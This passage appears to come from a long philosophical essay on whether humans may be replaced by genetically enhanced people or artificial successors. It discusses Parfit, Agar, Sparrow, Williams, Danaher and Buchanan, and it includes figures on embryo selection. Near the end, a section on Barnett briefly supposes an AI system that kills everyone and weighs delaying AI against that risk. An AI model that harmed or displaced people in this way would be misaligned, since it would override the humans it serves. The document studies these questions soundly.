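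There are other reasons to look after the planet. Some of the damage will affect children who are already alive, and people may value forests for their own sake. Some people also appeal to the rights of later generations. Parfit doubted that this appeal was enough, and cited a man who wrote to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. His mother had been 14 when he was born, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit thought the man could waive any right to a better start. It is even harder to claim that future people have a right to a quality of life above 50 if 50 is already better than ours.

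Parfit therefore proposed comparing the people who will live with the different people who could have lived instead. If both groups are the same size, the outcome with the worse-off group is worse, so the outcome with the ten at 90 is better. Parfit thought the objection to depletion was just as strong as it would be if the same ten people had dropped from 90 to 50, and more of the people he knew agreed than disagreed.

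The principle applies regardless of why one group is better off. It would be better if the ten at 90 came next, whether they owed their well-being to clean rivers or to genetic enhancement. Shiller later used non-identity in his argument for artificial successors. Someone who accepts the principle for clean rivers but rejects it for artificial successors must appeal to something other than well-being, such as a special loyalty to humanity.

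It still doesn't follow that anyone may kill existing people. McMahan points out that Parfit's principle applies when the same number of people will ever live, whichever choice we make. If someone kills ten people and creates ten more, twenty people have lived instead of ten. McMahan also compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating a new person who will live to 60. Both choices add sixty years of life, but it is hard to believe we have equally strong reasons to do each. We can therefore condemn depletion on behalf of people who might have existed, and still not treat existing people as replaceable.

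### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit also needed a principle for cases where the number of people differs. The simplest is the total view, but in the table it ranks the thousand people at 1 above the ten at 90. He called the general result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger possible population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. He compared this larger population to a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop of milk but together might hold the greatest mass of it.

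The average view avoids this, but Parfit noted that a version counting only the people alive after we act implies that it would be better to kill everyone except the most ecstatic. He looked for a theory that avoided such results and also solved the non-identity problem, but did not find one. Singer wrote in 2011 that nobody had yet produced a view that most philosophers found even tolerably satisfactory.

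The Repugnant Conclusion is awkward for anyone who wants to use the total view to justify replacing humans with superior successors. The ten at 90 may be better than the ten at 50, but by the same reasoning the thousand at 1 should replace the ten at 90, even though the thousand are not superior. Singer noticed a similar implication in the argument about pigs. If it is good to create happy life, perhaps we should eliminate almost all humans and fill the planet with a much larger number of small happy animals, such as mice.

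A defender of superior successors could reply that such beings would produce more well-being from the same land and energy than either mice or a crowd of people with drab lives. This may be true of some possible beings, but the case for them would then depend on how efficiently they turn resources into well-being. There would be a stronger case for a less intelligent creature if it did this better.

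## From 1997: Genetic enhancement and the prospect of two human classes

The philosophers' examples don't explain where the happier people come from, but Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton, suggested in *Remaking Eden* (1997) how they might arise. Parents already pay for early schooling to give their children an advantage, and he expected them to buy genes for the same reason once clinics could sell them. The children would pass these genes on and buy more for their own children. Silver set one scene in 2350, when a tenth of Americans belong to a gene-enriched class called the "GenRich", which runs the economy while the unenhanced "Naturals" do the menial jobs. Eventually, in a passage quoted in *The Case for Enhancing People* (Bailey, 2011), the two classes become "entirely separate species", with about as much romantic interest in each other as a human has in a chimpanzee.

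Each couple in this story wants the best for its own child, and the Naturals lose their place through a long series of private purchases, without anyone using force. Silver wasn't trying to frighten anyone off the technology. *Liberation Biology*, an interview with him in Reason, introduces him as a happy warrior against "bio-Luddites". He thought parental demand would make the technology unstoppable, whether or not it was desirable.

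### A treaty to protect the species

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, proposed a treaty to prevent the future that Silver had forecast. Under their draft, countries would prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm deliberately altered in a heritable way. They wanted both to become international crimes. The draft makes no exception for medicine, so it would ban removing the gene for a fatal childhood disease as well as raising a child's intelligence.

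They argued that altering the species concerns everyone, and that no scientist, company or country has the right to make that decision alone. A ban would put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, since they would have to get the law changed first. The ban had to be international because laboratories can move to another country.

Annas and colleagues argued that if enhancement works, the new "posthumans" would probably see ordinary people as inferior, even as savages "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary people might see this coming and kill the posthumans first. Each side's fear would make it more dangerous to the other, so violence could start even if most people would rather live in peace. They concluded that species-altering experiments are potential weapons of mass destruction.

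This seems overdone, because a pre-emptive strike makes sense only if there are two separate sides, and the first enhanced children would have unenhanced parents and grandparents. Annas and colleagues also don't mention that ordinary people would have their best chance of winning while the posthumans were few and young, so most of those they killed would be children. The preamble expresses concern that altered people might lose their human rights, but none of the draft's six articles guarantees the rights of a child born in breach of the ban. Annas and colleagues also tie human rights to membership of the human species, which leaves a posthuman's rights in doubt. Basing rights on rational agency would protect both groups.

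Governments never adopted the treaty. The United Nations spent two years discussing a narrower proposal by France and Germany that covered only cloning. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003), the legal committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks. In February 2005 the committee instead backed a declaration against reproductive cloning. McCook's *UN bans reproductive cloning* reported that the declaration is not legally binding.

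### May unenhanced people prevent it?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar defended enhancement in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004) and then became more worried. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he still accepts moderate enhancements, which take nobody beyond the best unenhanced humans, but he opposes radical ones. Drawing on Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, and Gyngell (2012), in *Enhancing the Species*, his argument runs roughly as follows:

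1. Radically enhanced people would have such different interests and abilities that they and ordinary humans would rarely want children together. On one common definition of a species, they would be a new one.
2. Much of what humans value is valuable for creatures like us. Posthumans might care no more about our music and friendships than we care about picking lice out of each other's hair.
3. Posthumans would have little need of our cooperation, so we could not rely on them to treat us well. People who expected to live for many centuries would have more to lose from disease than we do, and might think this justified medical experiments on us.
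4. When a step could go very badly, the people who want to take it must show that it very probably won't.
5. Preventing posthumans wrongs none of them, because they do not exist. Agar calls this "mere existential prejudice" and distinguishes it from racism, which harms actual people.

Agar concludes that humans may ban radical enhancement. The fifth step of his argument resembles Narveson's claim that a child nobody conceives has not been deprived of anything. But a ban also restricts existing people, such as would-be parents, so Agar still has to show that the danger is serious enough to justify it.

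Gyngell describes an objection to the second step. Agar's view implies that if our ancestors had been just like chimpanzees and able to turn themselves into humans, they would have had no reason to do so. John Harris is glad that no ape ancestor had the power to preserve itself at our expense. Agar could reply that our being glad now would not have given the ape a reason to become human.

Persson (2012), in *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?*, argues that harm to humans does not by itself justify a ban on enhanced people, because some harms are permissible. If a better café opens across the road and yours has to close, you are worse off, but nobody has wronged you. Persson argues that only impermissible harm would give humans a reason to prevent enhanced people from existing, and that morally enhanced people are unlikely to cause any.

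That is a large condition, because in Silver's forecast parents pay for a competitive advantage, and a more sensitive conscience may not be one. So Agar's worry still applies to children who are only cleverer or stronger. Permissible harms also probably give people some reason to avoid them. A café owner who also owns the empty shop opposite doesn't have to let it to a rival, although he must not burn it down once the rival has moved in. Similarly, people can decline to enhance their own children, or vote against paying to enhance other people's, without showing that anyone would wrong them, but they need a much better reason to imprison a doctor who provides enhancement. *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own* (Agar 2013) shifted the argument to whether enhanced beings would have a higher moral status.

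### The case for going ahead

In 2001, Savulescu published his principle of procreative beneficence, a more specific version of the parental obligation that Sparrow criticised. It holds that couples should select, from the children they could have, the one "who is expected to have the best life", as quoted by Anomaly and Johnson in *The Ethics of Genetic Enhancement*. The chosen child can hardly complain about being selected, because that child would not have existed if the couple had chosen differently (the non-identity problem).

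Anomaly and Johnson distinguish positional goods, such as height, whose value depends on how much of them other people have, from all-purpose goods, such as a healthy heart. If some parents buy height, other children might complain, because they become relatively shorter. If all parents buy it, they all spend money and hardly anyone gains. The case for enhancement is much better for healthy hearts, and Naturals fare better too, because they lose nothing when a GenRich neighbour avoids a heart attack.

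Anomaly and Johnson also warn that a ban could increase inequality, because only the richest could afford black-market prices. It might, but a few hundred illegally enhanced people would be a much smaller problem than an enhanced tenth of the population.

Harris avoids some of the difficulty through his definition of enhancement. He and Sarah Chan defined it as any intervention that "increases our general capabilities for human flourishing", so a change that made people's lives worse would not count. This makes enhancement easy to support, but parents would still have to work out which changes qualify.

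Bailey, the science correspondent of *Reason*, answers Annas and colleagues by arguing that political equality never depended on biology. Slavery and aristocracy were common when everyone was unenhanced, and people ended them by changing their political ideals. Liberal states already apply the same law to the brilliant and the stupid, so they could apply it to the enhanced and the unenhanced. He adds that liberal institutions have increasingly restrained powerful groups from wiping out weaker ones, and he sees no reason for this to stop.

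Bailey is right that equal genes did not bring about equal rights, but liberal institutions have protected people less reliably than he suggests. Virginia had a constitution and elections when it sterilised Carrie Buck, and the United States had both when it drove Native Americans off their land. The victims in both cases had little political power. The sociologist James Hughes hopes that chimpanzees, humans and posthumans will all have rights as persons. Agar makes a related point in reply, that humans are far more powerful than chimpanzees and have not yet given them political protection.

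Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, doubts that enhanced people would want to dominate anyone. She points out that academic mathematicians reason far better than the average person and have not produced a supremacist movement. Karl Pearson, a professor of applied mathematics, is a counterexample, since he called for the expulsion of races he considered inferior. Most of his colleagues did not, which supports her broader point that ability alone does not make people supremacists.

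### Last year's model

Silver and Annas both imagined a single enhanced class. Sparrow argues in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015) and *Yesterday's child* (2019) that this class would soon divide by age. Doctors can edit an embryo only once. If the technology improves as quickly as consumer electronics, children conceived in 2035 will have significantly better genes than those conceived in 2030, and those conceived in 2040 will have better ones still. People now spend perhaps twenty or thirty years near the peak of their powers relative to others. Sparrow thinks this might shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, followed by a long decline. Public funding wouldn't solve the problem, because the state would have to upgrade the whole population every few years, and some enhancements can't be upgraded at all.

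Sparrow concludes that even the people who would get certain enhancements might rationally prefer to prohibit them. His argument also counts against claiming land or power on grounds of superiority. The thirty thousand would lose their claim as soon as a better-designed cohort grew up. They would do better to defend a rule that protects people regardless of how they compare with others, which would also protect the Naturals.

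All this depends on how quickly genetic enhancements improve. Sparrow accepts that if major improvements take decades, obsolescence will look much like ordinary ageing. He also notes that it takes a long time to find out whether a genetic change has worked, because the child has to grow up first.

### What embryo selection can add

The nearest thing to Silver's market is polygenic embryo selection. A couple has several embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and a laboratory scores each one by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The clinic then transfers the embryo with the best score. This only selects among children the couple could have had anyway, without adding new genes.

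The expected gain over an average embryo is roughly

gain = *E* × *σ* × √(*r*² / 2)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the trait (15 points for IQ) and *r*² is the share of the population's variation that the score explains. *E* is how far the best of the embryos will typically be above their average, in standard deviations: 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The division by two is there because scores vary only about half as much among siblings as in the whole population. For IQ, the formula gives these gains:

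| Embryos to choose from | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 8.4 points |

The peer-reviewed *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that selecting embryos with the technology of the time would produce an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points, or about 2.5 centimetres of height. Having more embryos to choose from adds surprisingly little to the gain, less than better polygenic scores would.

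The result for any one child is very uncertain. Siblings' IQs typically differ from their family's average by about 10 points, much more than the gain of 2.8. On these assumptions, the selected child would outscore an unselected sibling only about 57% of the time. Karavani and colleagues also looked at large families with adult children and found that the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

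The table probably overstates the gains, too. Scores for IQ predict differences within families less well than differences between strangers, because they partly reflect the kind of home that parents provide, and embryos from one couple would share a home. Most scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, and some couples have only one or two usable embryos. Finally, the aim of Savulescu's principle is the best life, and three IQ points may contribute very little to that.

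None of this has prevented sales. Genomic Prediction began selling polygenic tests for disease risk in 2019, and Orchid followed. In 2025 Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began offering American IVF patients IQ predictions as well.

### Editing embryos since 2018

Editing could in principle do more, because it can give a child variants that neither parent has. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins were not ill, so this was closer to enhancement than to treatment. The edits did not reproduce the natural variant that protects some people from HIV, and nobody has shown that the twins are resistant. Anomaly and Johnson mention evidence that the same kind of change can improve memory, but nobody has shown this in the twins. A Chinese court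 sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019 and confirmed that a third edited child had been born. By the end of 2025 nobody else had credibly reported the birth of a gene-edited child.

Laboratory work since then has mostly supported caution. Zuccaro and colleagues (2020) used the editing tool CRISPR to cut a gene linked to blindness in human embryos. About half the cuts went unrepaired, and cells then lost part or all of the chromosome. Newer tools that change single letters of DNA without cutting both strands may be safer, but a trait like intelligence involves thousands of variants, most with tiny effects.

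In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher and colleagues (2025), including Savulescu and Gyngell, calculated what editing many genetic variants at once might achieve. In theory, changing a fairly small number could greatly reduce a person's risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia. They cite a prediction that such editing will become feasible within three decades. Their calculations assume that scientists know which variants cause the effects, and that the effects still add up when many variants are edited together, which nobody has tested in people.

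At least three American start-ups were planning to work on embryo editing in 2025. Manhattan Genomics and Preventive said they wanted to prevent inherited disease, while Bootstrap Bio was more open about enhancement.

The law is much stricter about editing embryos than about selecting them. Baylis and colleagues (2020) found 96 countries with relevant policies, of which 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo (five of them with exceptions) and none explicitly allowed it. China made it a crime in 2021. In the United States, Congress has since 2015 prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials, which in practice bans them. *Heritable human genome editing* cites Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty, which permits changes to the genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to alter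 descendants. Annas and colleagues therefore got much of the ban they wanted, though mostly through national laws and without a global treaty. American IVF patients, by contrast, may select embryos for almost any trait.

### How slowly a superior class would form

Suppose a family selects embryos in every generation and gains 3 IQ points each time. If its members marry outsiders, each child inherits on average half of the enhanced parent's advantage and gains another 3 points from selection. The advantage goes from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25 and never exceeds 6, which is smaller than many differences between siblings.

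If the selected marry only each other, the gains accumulate. An advantage of 30 points might justify talk of a separate class. It would take ten generations, or about 270 years, assuming the scores stay accurate and nobody drops out. Silver's date of 2350 therefore looks quite reasonable, but he has the order of events backwards. In his story the GenRich become different and then lose interest in marrying Naturals, whereas with embryo selection they would have to refuse to marry Naturals for centuries before they became very different.

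Kornienko makes a similar point about separate species. Any two people differ at about 3 million places in their DNA, and she thinks a new species might need at least twice that difference. Parents would also want different traits for their children, such as musical talent or physical strength, so the enhanced would not be much alike. Some finches in the Galápagos did become reproductively isolated within two generations, because the hybrids' large beaks put off the local birds. But humans marry across class lines fairly often, and Kornienko thinks only a totalitarian state could stop them.

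A class that merely believes itself superior could form much sooner. Kornienko notes that racists have treated other people as a separate subspecies without any genetic reason. Galton also lacked genetic evidence when he ranked the whole of London by income. Parents who have paid for a high-scoring embryo may expect the score to impress schools and employers, and it may impress some of them.

Two technologies could shorten the wait. If scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from embryonic cells, they could breed several generations in a laboratory within a few years and select at each step, but nobody has done this with human cells. Editing many genetic variants at once could produce large differences in a single generation. Visscher and colleagues suggest this might become feasible in the 2050s. If it does, and if governments lift their bans immediately, the first edited children would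 reach the usual age for running companies and countries in about 2100.

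## From 2006: May humans side with humanity against better beings?

Agar and Annas wanted to prevent the creation of enhanced people because such people might treat everyone else badly. In *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (2006) considered a harder case, in which the superior beings mean well. He imagined aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned from long experience that too much cultural independence causes instability and injustice. They therefore propose to manage the Earth and painlessly remove humans' prejudices, along with as much of their culture as necessary. Some humans, whom Williams calls collaborators, support the plan. Others resist under the banner "Defend humanity".

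Williams then imagined the aliens concluding that humans are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will not improve until humans are gone. A collaborator who has accepted the aliens' impartial standards might be reluctant to go along with this, but could not be sure that the reluctance was more than another self-serving prejudice. Williams thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

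### Why loyalty might need no licence

Williams denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. People who feel insignificant because the universe is so large mistakenly imagine that human life has failed a test. For the same reason, people who favour humans can say that humans matter more to them without claiming that humans matter more than other creatures in some absolute sense. For example, rescuers who hear that there are people in a burning building don't ask how rational or self-aware the occupants are before trying to save them.

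Singer thinks that how wrong it is to kill something depends on that individual's characteristics, such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asked why these should count when being human does not. If they count because we value them, then being human counts too, because we also value humanity. If they count because the universe is simply better for containing them, we are relying on the cosmic point of view again, and on the flattering idea that our own best features are being "cheered on by the universe".

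This is awkward for the thirty thousand, who say that a world of better reasoners would be better in absolute terms. But they could say instead that it would be better from a human point of view. Teaching notes on the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, point out that critics of human privilege can also speak from that point of view. A collaborator may care more about wisdom and happiness than about species, and this is as much a human attitude as loyalty is. Williams's argument therefore puts the two sides on the same footing, though the resisters might have hoped it would favour them.

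Williams also attacked the idea of an ideal observer, an imaginary judge who takes in everyone's suffering equally and whose verdict some utilitarians treat as a guide. He thought that anyone who really took in all that suffering would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu both reply that the observer would take in happiness as well. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams by recalling Ivan Karamazov's question in Dostoevsky's novel, whether anyone would agree to build a happy world on the torture of one child. Singer seems to have the better argument, because even if no human could bear to be the observer, that wouldn't show that the observer would add things up wrongly.

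### The comparison with racism

Savulescu's essay *What Do We Owe the Gods?* (2009) argues that we have duties to posthumans and radically enhanced people, and that loyalty to humanity is a prejudice like racism or sexism. Williams had tried to answer this charge in advance by observing that racists and sexists rarely treated race or sex as a reason in itself. They either discriminated without explaining themselves or, when pressed, made false claims about intelligence and character, as Galton did about Africans. People who favour humans openly give being human as their reason, and they don't need false claims to support it.

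Savulescu answers that this difference is an accident of history, since a racist could appeal to race directly and a defender of humanity could give a bad excuse, such as that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that Williams admitted the difference might show only how deep the human prejudice goes. That seems a fair account of Williams, but it doesn't answer the charge, because appealing to race openly is still racist.

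Savulescu also says that species is arbitrary, because it depends on who can interbreed or on the structure of chromosomes. He asks us to suppose that half the population turns out to be made of silicon. Most of us probably wouldn't be very bothered, so he concludes that species membership can't be what we care about. Grau and Patrone (2013, *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*) both defend Williams against Savulescu. Grau answers that we care about the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics, and that our silicon neighbours would fall under it. But this answer creates a problem for anyone who wants to use species loyalty against artificial successors. If silicon people count as human because they have always lived among us as neighbours, then artificial beings who grew up among us might come to count as human too.

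The question in the teaching notes is which group loyalties are acceptable. This is more useful than asking whether species loyalty has the same form as racism, because all group loyalties have much the same form. Racism is wrong largely because of what racists do to people, such as taking their land or their votes. Parents also favour their own children, but they can do so without robbing anyone. Species loyalty would resemble racism if humans used it to enslave a conscious machine or deny an enhanced adult the vote, but it is much closer to family loyalty when people use it only to refuse to be replaced.

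Williams also noticed that critically minded people tend to dislike group loyalty in dominant groups and approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. In his story, humans are the weaker party and resemble a small nation resisting assimilation. But at present they are the dominant species, and Williams allowed that critics of speciesism often have a point about how people treat animals. Deneen (2002), in *Finding humanity in movie aliens*, worried that the benign prejudice behind human rights may be inseparable from worse ones, such as seeing the universe as a resource for our benefit.

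Species loyalty is least useful against the thirty thousand, because they are human. Williams stipulated that his aliens could never interbreed with us, but the first of Silver's GenRich would be the grandchildren of ordinary humans. To exclude them, the resisters would have to redefine humanity as the unenhanced, which would mean sorting people by their genes, as eugenicists wanted to do.

### Could an impartial person resist?

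Savulescu says that people could resist the aliens out of self-interest even if morality required them to give way, much as a soldier might have most reason to desert. Grau objects that this doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether an impartial moralist could *morally* justify resistance. Savulescu sometimes allows that special relations may justify a little partiality towards humans. But he also accepts that cleverer people have more of a right to live (the scalar reading of moral status), and he concludes that we might have reason to create "such vastly superior lives" in preference to continuing the human line.

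Singer says more bluntly that he would side with whoever does what is right, even if that meant removing our species, although he thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever decide that we should be removed.

Williams, Savulescu and Singer all make the choice starker than it needs to be. A moral rule can apply to everyone and still let each of us favour our own group. "No group has to die out for another group's benefit" is such a rule, and the aliens could invoke it against us. It also answers Williams's worry about self-serving prejudice, because people who would grant the aliens the same protection are not merely serving themselves. A collaborator who accepts this rule can support the aliens' courts and schools and still refuse to let humanity die out for their benefit.

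### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen's defence of a bias in favour of existing value offers a reason besides loyalty to prefer humanity to a better replacement. In an essay published in 2011, the Oxford political philosopher argued that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep that particular thing, not just to maintain the amount of value in the world. The owner of a good painting need not exchange it for a slightly better one. An owner who always did so would be treating paintings as Singer's farmer treats pigs, as receptacles for something else.

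Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement can outweigh this bias. Suppose, for illustration, that existing things count for a fifth more than their value. A life with a value of 50 then counts as 60, which is enough to justify keeping it over a replacement with a value of 59, but not over one with a value of 90. So the bias gives little protection against successors who are far better off than we are, which is the kind that advocates of replacement usually have in mind.

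It is also unclear what we should preserve. Everyone now alive will die, so it must be something that outlasts them, such as the human way of life. A successor who carried on our culture could keep most of that if it means our music, languages and sciences, but even the most devoted artificial successor would end it if it means being born helpless, growing up in a family and growing old. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, conclude that Cohen's view offers no strong, sweeping objection to enhancement and may even support some of it. A drug that kept ageing minds sharp, for example, would preserve something valuable. The bias also protects the successors once they exist.

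Johann Frick, who defends Narveson's asymmetry, argued in a 2017 article that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He thinks the appropriate response is to sustain humanity, which doesn't require creating as many happy people as possible. Frick can therefore regret human extinction without accepting the total view or its Repugnant Conclusion. But he explains humanity's value partly by its capacities for language, reasoning, morality and art. A successor with all these capacities might have the same kind of value, unless being descended from us also matters.

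Frick's argument also works better against replacement than against lesser forms of displacement. A few million people living comfortably in Bernal's human zoo would keep humanity in existence, so someone who objects to the zoo must be objecting to the loss of control rather than to extinction.

### Later generations and artificial offspring

Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of the meaning in our lives depends on other people living after us. Danaher describes Scheffler's two thought experiments in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. In the first, you live a normal life but know that a catastrophe will destroy humanity thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects many of your projects would then seem pointless. There would be little reason to look for a cure for cancer, for example, if hardly anyone would be around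 to need it. In the second, nobody dies early, but everyone becomes infertile, so no more children are born. Scheffler thinks people would still despair, which suggests that they care about the survival of human life in general as well as about their own relatives.

These reactions are predictions, and some people don't share them. Danaher admits that readers who lack them are unlikely to be moved by the rest of his argument, which runs as follows:

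1. The lives of those who exist after we die are an important source of meaning in our own lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to secure what gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to ensure that such lives continue.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely to do this than biological children.
5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

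Danaher uses "artificial offspring" to mean beings, typically robots, that people make and that perceive the world much as we do, share many of our values and resist disease far better. He argues that nothing in the infertility case suggests that genes are what matters. People want someone to continue their sciences, arts and moral causes, and a sturdier successor would be less likely to let these lapse. He claims only that we have a prudential reason to create such offspring, for the sake of our own lives, and that moral obligations might outweigh it. He also allows that people could keep having biological children.

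If Danaher is right about the genes, the argument of *Death and the Afterlife* gives us no reason to insist on human successors. But his argument doesn't favour successors for being *superior*. His offspring sustain our projects because they care about the same things we do, and the more they surpass us, the less likely they may be to share our concerns. Our music means as little to Agar's posthumans as picking lice, so they would be no comfort to a composer. Even Danaher's robots would disappoint a cancer researcher, since they wouldn't get cancer. His general answer to such losses is that the offspring might make up for them by achieving things we value but can't achieve ourselves.

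He is less convincing about consciousness. He says that we infer other people's experiences from their behaviour and should do the same for artificial offspring. On his view, the possibility that they feel nothing should trouble us no more than it does with future humans. But future humans will have brains like ours, which is further evidence that they will have experiences like ours. A machine built to behave like a person might do so for some reason other than having experiences. If artificial offspring feel nothing, nobody will be there to enjoy the music, and it is doubtful that the composer's project will have survived.

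In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler added that people have reasons of love for humanity, besides their interest in having successors. It is harder to transfer love to a replacement than to hand over a project. A father whose daughter disappears is not consoled by the arrival of a cleverer girl who continues what his daughter was doing. If people love humanity in this way, an artificial heir to human culture wouldn't make up for all of their loss. They might come to love the heir as well, but that wouldn't make the two interchangeable.

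### People now alive, or the species?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, distinguishes loyalty to people alive now from loyalty to the human species. He cares about existing people, including himself and his family, but sees much less reason to care what species their successors are, since each generation is replaced by the next anyway.

The two loyalties have different implications. Both are reasons to oppose an AI system that kills everyone. But if artificial beings gradually replace future children while everyone now alive is well looked after, someone loyal only to existing people has no objection except where those people mind. They may even have a reason to hurry. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, each year of delay would mean 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of a population of eight billion. By this rough estimate,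 someone loyal only to existing people should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone loyal to the species would wait much longer.

Barnett's distinction is clear, but the two loyalties are hard to separate in practice because many existing people care about what comes after them. Douglas notes that parents can be partial towards children who don't exist yet, for example by setting aside money for them that other people could use just as well. But parents who save for a child usually expect to have one, and saying that they may insist on human children existing at all, when happier artificial ones could exist instead, goes further. Still, most people would think it odd to ask a couple to justify wanting a child of their own kind.

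### "A preference toward my own kind"

Recent defences of humanity are often short and make little use of philosophical theory. Nina Panickssery (2025), in *Why I am not a successionist*, concedes that a definition of value which required "biological meat-humans" would be hard to justify. She opposes AI succession because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not have her family killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them.

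She would still accept very gradual improvement if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next, as when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas may be as admirable as humans, but they aren't descended from the chimpanzees.

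Panickssery says that the preference is hardwired, which by itself is a weak defence. One commenter replied that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. She needs to add that she endorses her preference on reflection and that acting on it need not wrong anybody. Both claims are plausible for a preference for one's own family. The same commenter could imagine successors who inspire more love than humans do, and would want to meet them before deciding. This is a reason to keep the decision open, but meeting them could show at most that his own preferences had changed.

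Panickssery also clarified in the comments that she prefers her family to yours, but that it would be weird for her to say you should prefer it too. She does expect most people to want the right to prefer their own families, and to want their species to exist.

### A permission to resist

A father who saves his own child from a fire instead of two strangers need not believe that this is the better outcome. He may wish that someone else had saved the strangers, and most people would still say he was allowed to save his child. Similarly, someone can agree that ten newcomers at 90 would be better than ten humans at 50 and still refuse to be replaced by them. Partiality can support a permission to resist replacement, but it can't prove that replacement would be worse, because it doesn't change how the two worlds rank.

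A permission to side with humanity has limits. Declining to create successors is easier to justify than attacking them once they exist, because if Narveson is right, declining deprives them of nothing. The permission may also no longer hold if using it would harm others enough, just as a father may not save his child by letting a whole city burn. It does not condemn couples who would rather have artificial offspring, although they can give up only their own claims, and everyone else's consent is a separate matter.

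The successors would also be permitted to favour their own. If they and we both needed the same farmland, that permission would not determine who should have it. Williams quotes the egoist philosopher Max Stirner, who said that the tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down. This is a poor way for groups that can talk to each other to settle a conflict. They would need rules both could accept, such as the non-aggression pact Williams mentions.

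But a permission to side with one's own is enough to answer the thirty thousand's claim to the planet. That claim would require everyone else to stand aside, and people with that permission have no duty to do so, even if the thirty thousand are right about which world would be better.

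## From 2009: Would enhanced people have a higher moral status?

So far the thirty thousand have argued that a world of enhanced people would be better. They could argue instead that each of them counts for more than an ordinary human. Most people think a human counts for more than a sheep, and they don't think the sheep's loyalty to its flock settles whether a farmer may slaughter it. If enhanced people are to ordinary humans as humans are to sheep, the rule against sacrificing people may not protect ordinary humans from them. Nozick raised this possibility with his visitors from another planet, and several philosophers debated it in detail from 2009.

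### A threshold or a scale

The threshold and scalar readings of moral status can lead to different verdicts about whom to save in an emergency. Suppose someone can score the capacity for practical reason so that the average adult gets 100.

A rescuer can reach only one of two sinking lifeboats. One holds six people who each score 80, and the other holds five who each score 120. If everyone above some pass mark counts equally, she should save the six, other things being equal. If status is proportional to the score, the six count for 480 and the five for 600, so she should save the five.

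The main difficulty for enhanced people who appeal to a scale of moral status is that the scale that puts them above us also puts some of us above others and lowers a person's status after a stroke. It also ranks the enhanced among themselves. If Sparrow is right about obsolescence, each new cohort would have a higher status than the one born five years earlier.

Someone could flatten the scale to make the differences between humans matter less. If status depends on the logarithm of the score, the rescuer should save the six after all. But she should still save eleven people at 120 rather than twelve at 80. Flattening the scale also shrinks the newcomers' lead, since someone who scores 10,000 would count only twice as much as someone who scores 100.

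McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, wrote that he knew of nobody who thought status was proportional in this way, although Savulescu accepted in the same year that cleverer people have more of a right to live. Eric Schwitzgebel raises the same problem for other measures in *Superhuman Moral Standing* (2026). We don't think that moody people, who feel more joy and more misery, deserve more consideration than placid people, or that creative people deserve more than dull ones.

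### Buchanan's defence of equality

The best-known defence of the threshold is Allen Buchanan's *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Persons owe their status to their capacity to be accountable to one another, by giving reasons and responding to them.
2. Anyone who has this capacity has the full status of a person, however well or badly they use it.
3. Increasing the capacity therefore produces "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".
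4. Persons are already inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the greater benefit of others, and it is hard to see what could improve on that.
5. Nobody has described what a being would need in order to qualify for a higher status, and until someone does, the idea is unconvincing.

Buchanan points out that people already differ greatly in how well they reason, and that this doesn't tempt us to rank them by moral status. He also admits that we may lack the imagination to describe a higher status, and that this wouldn't make one impossible.

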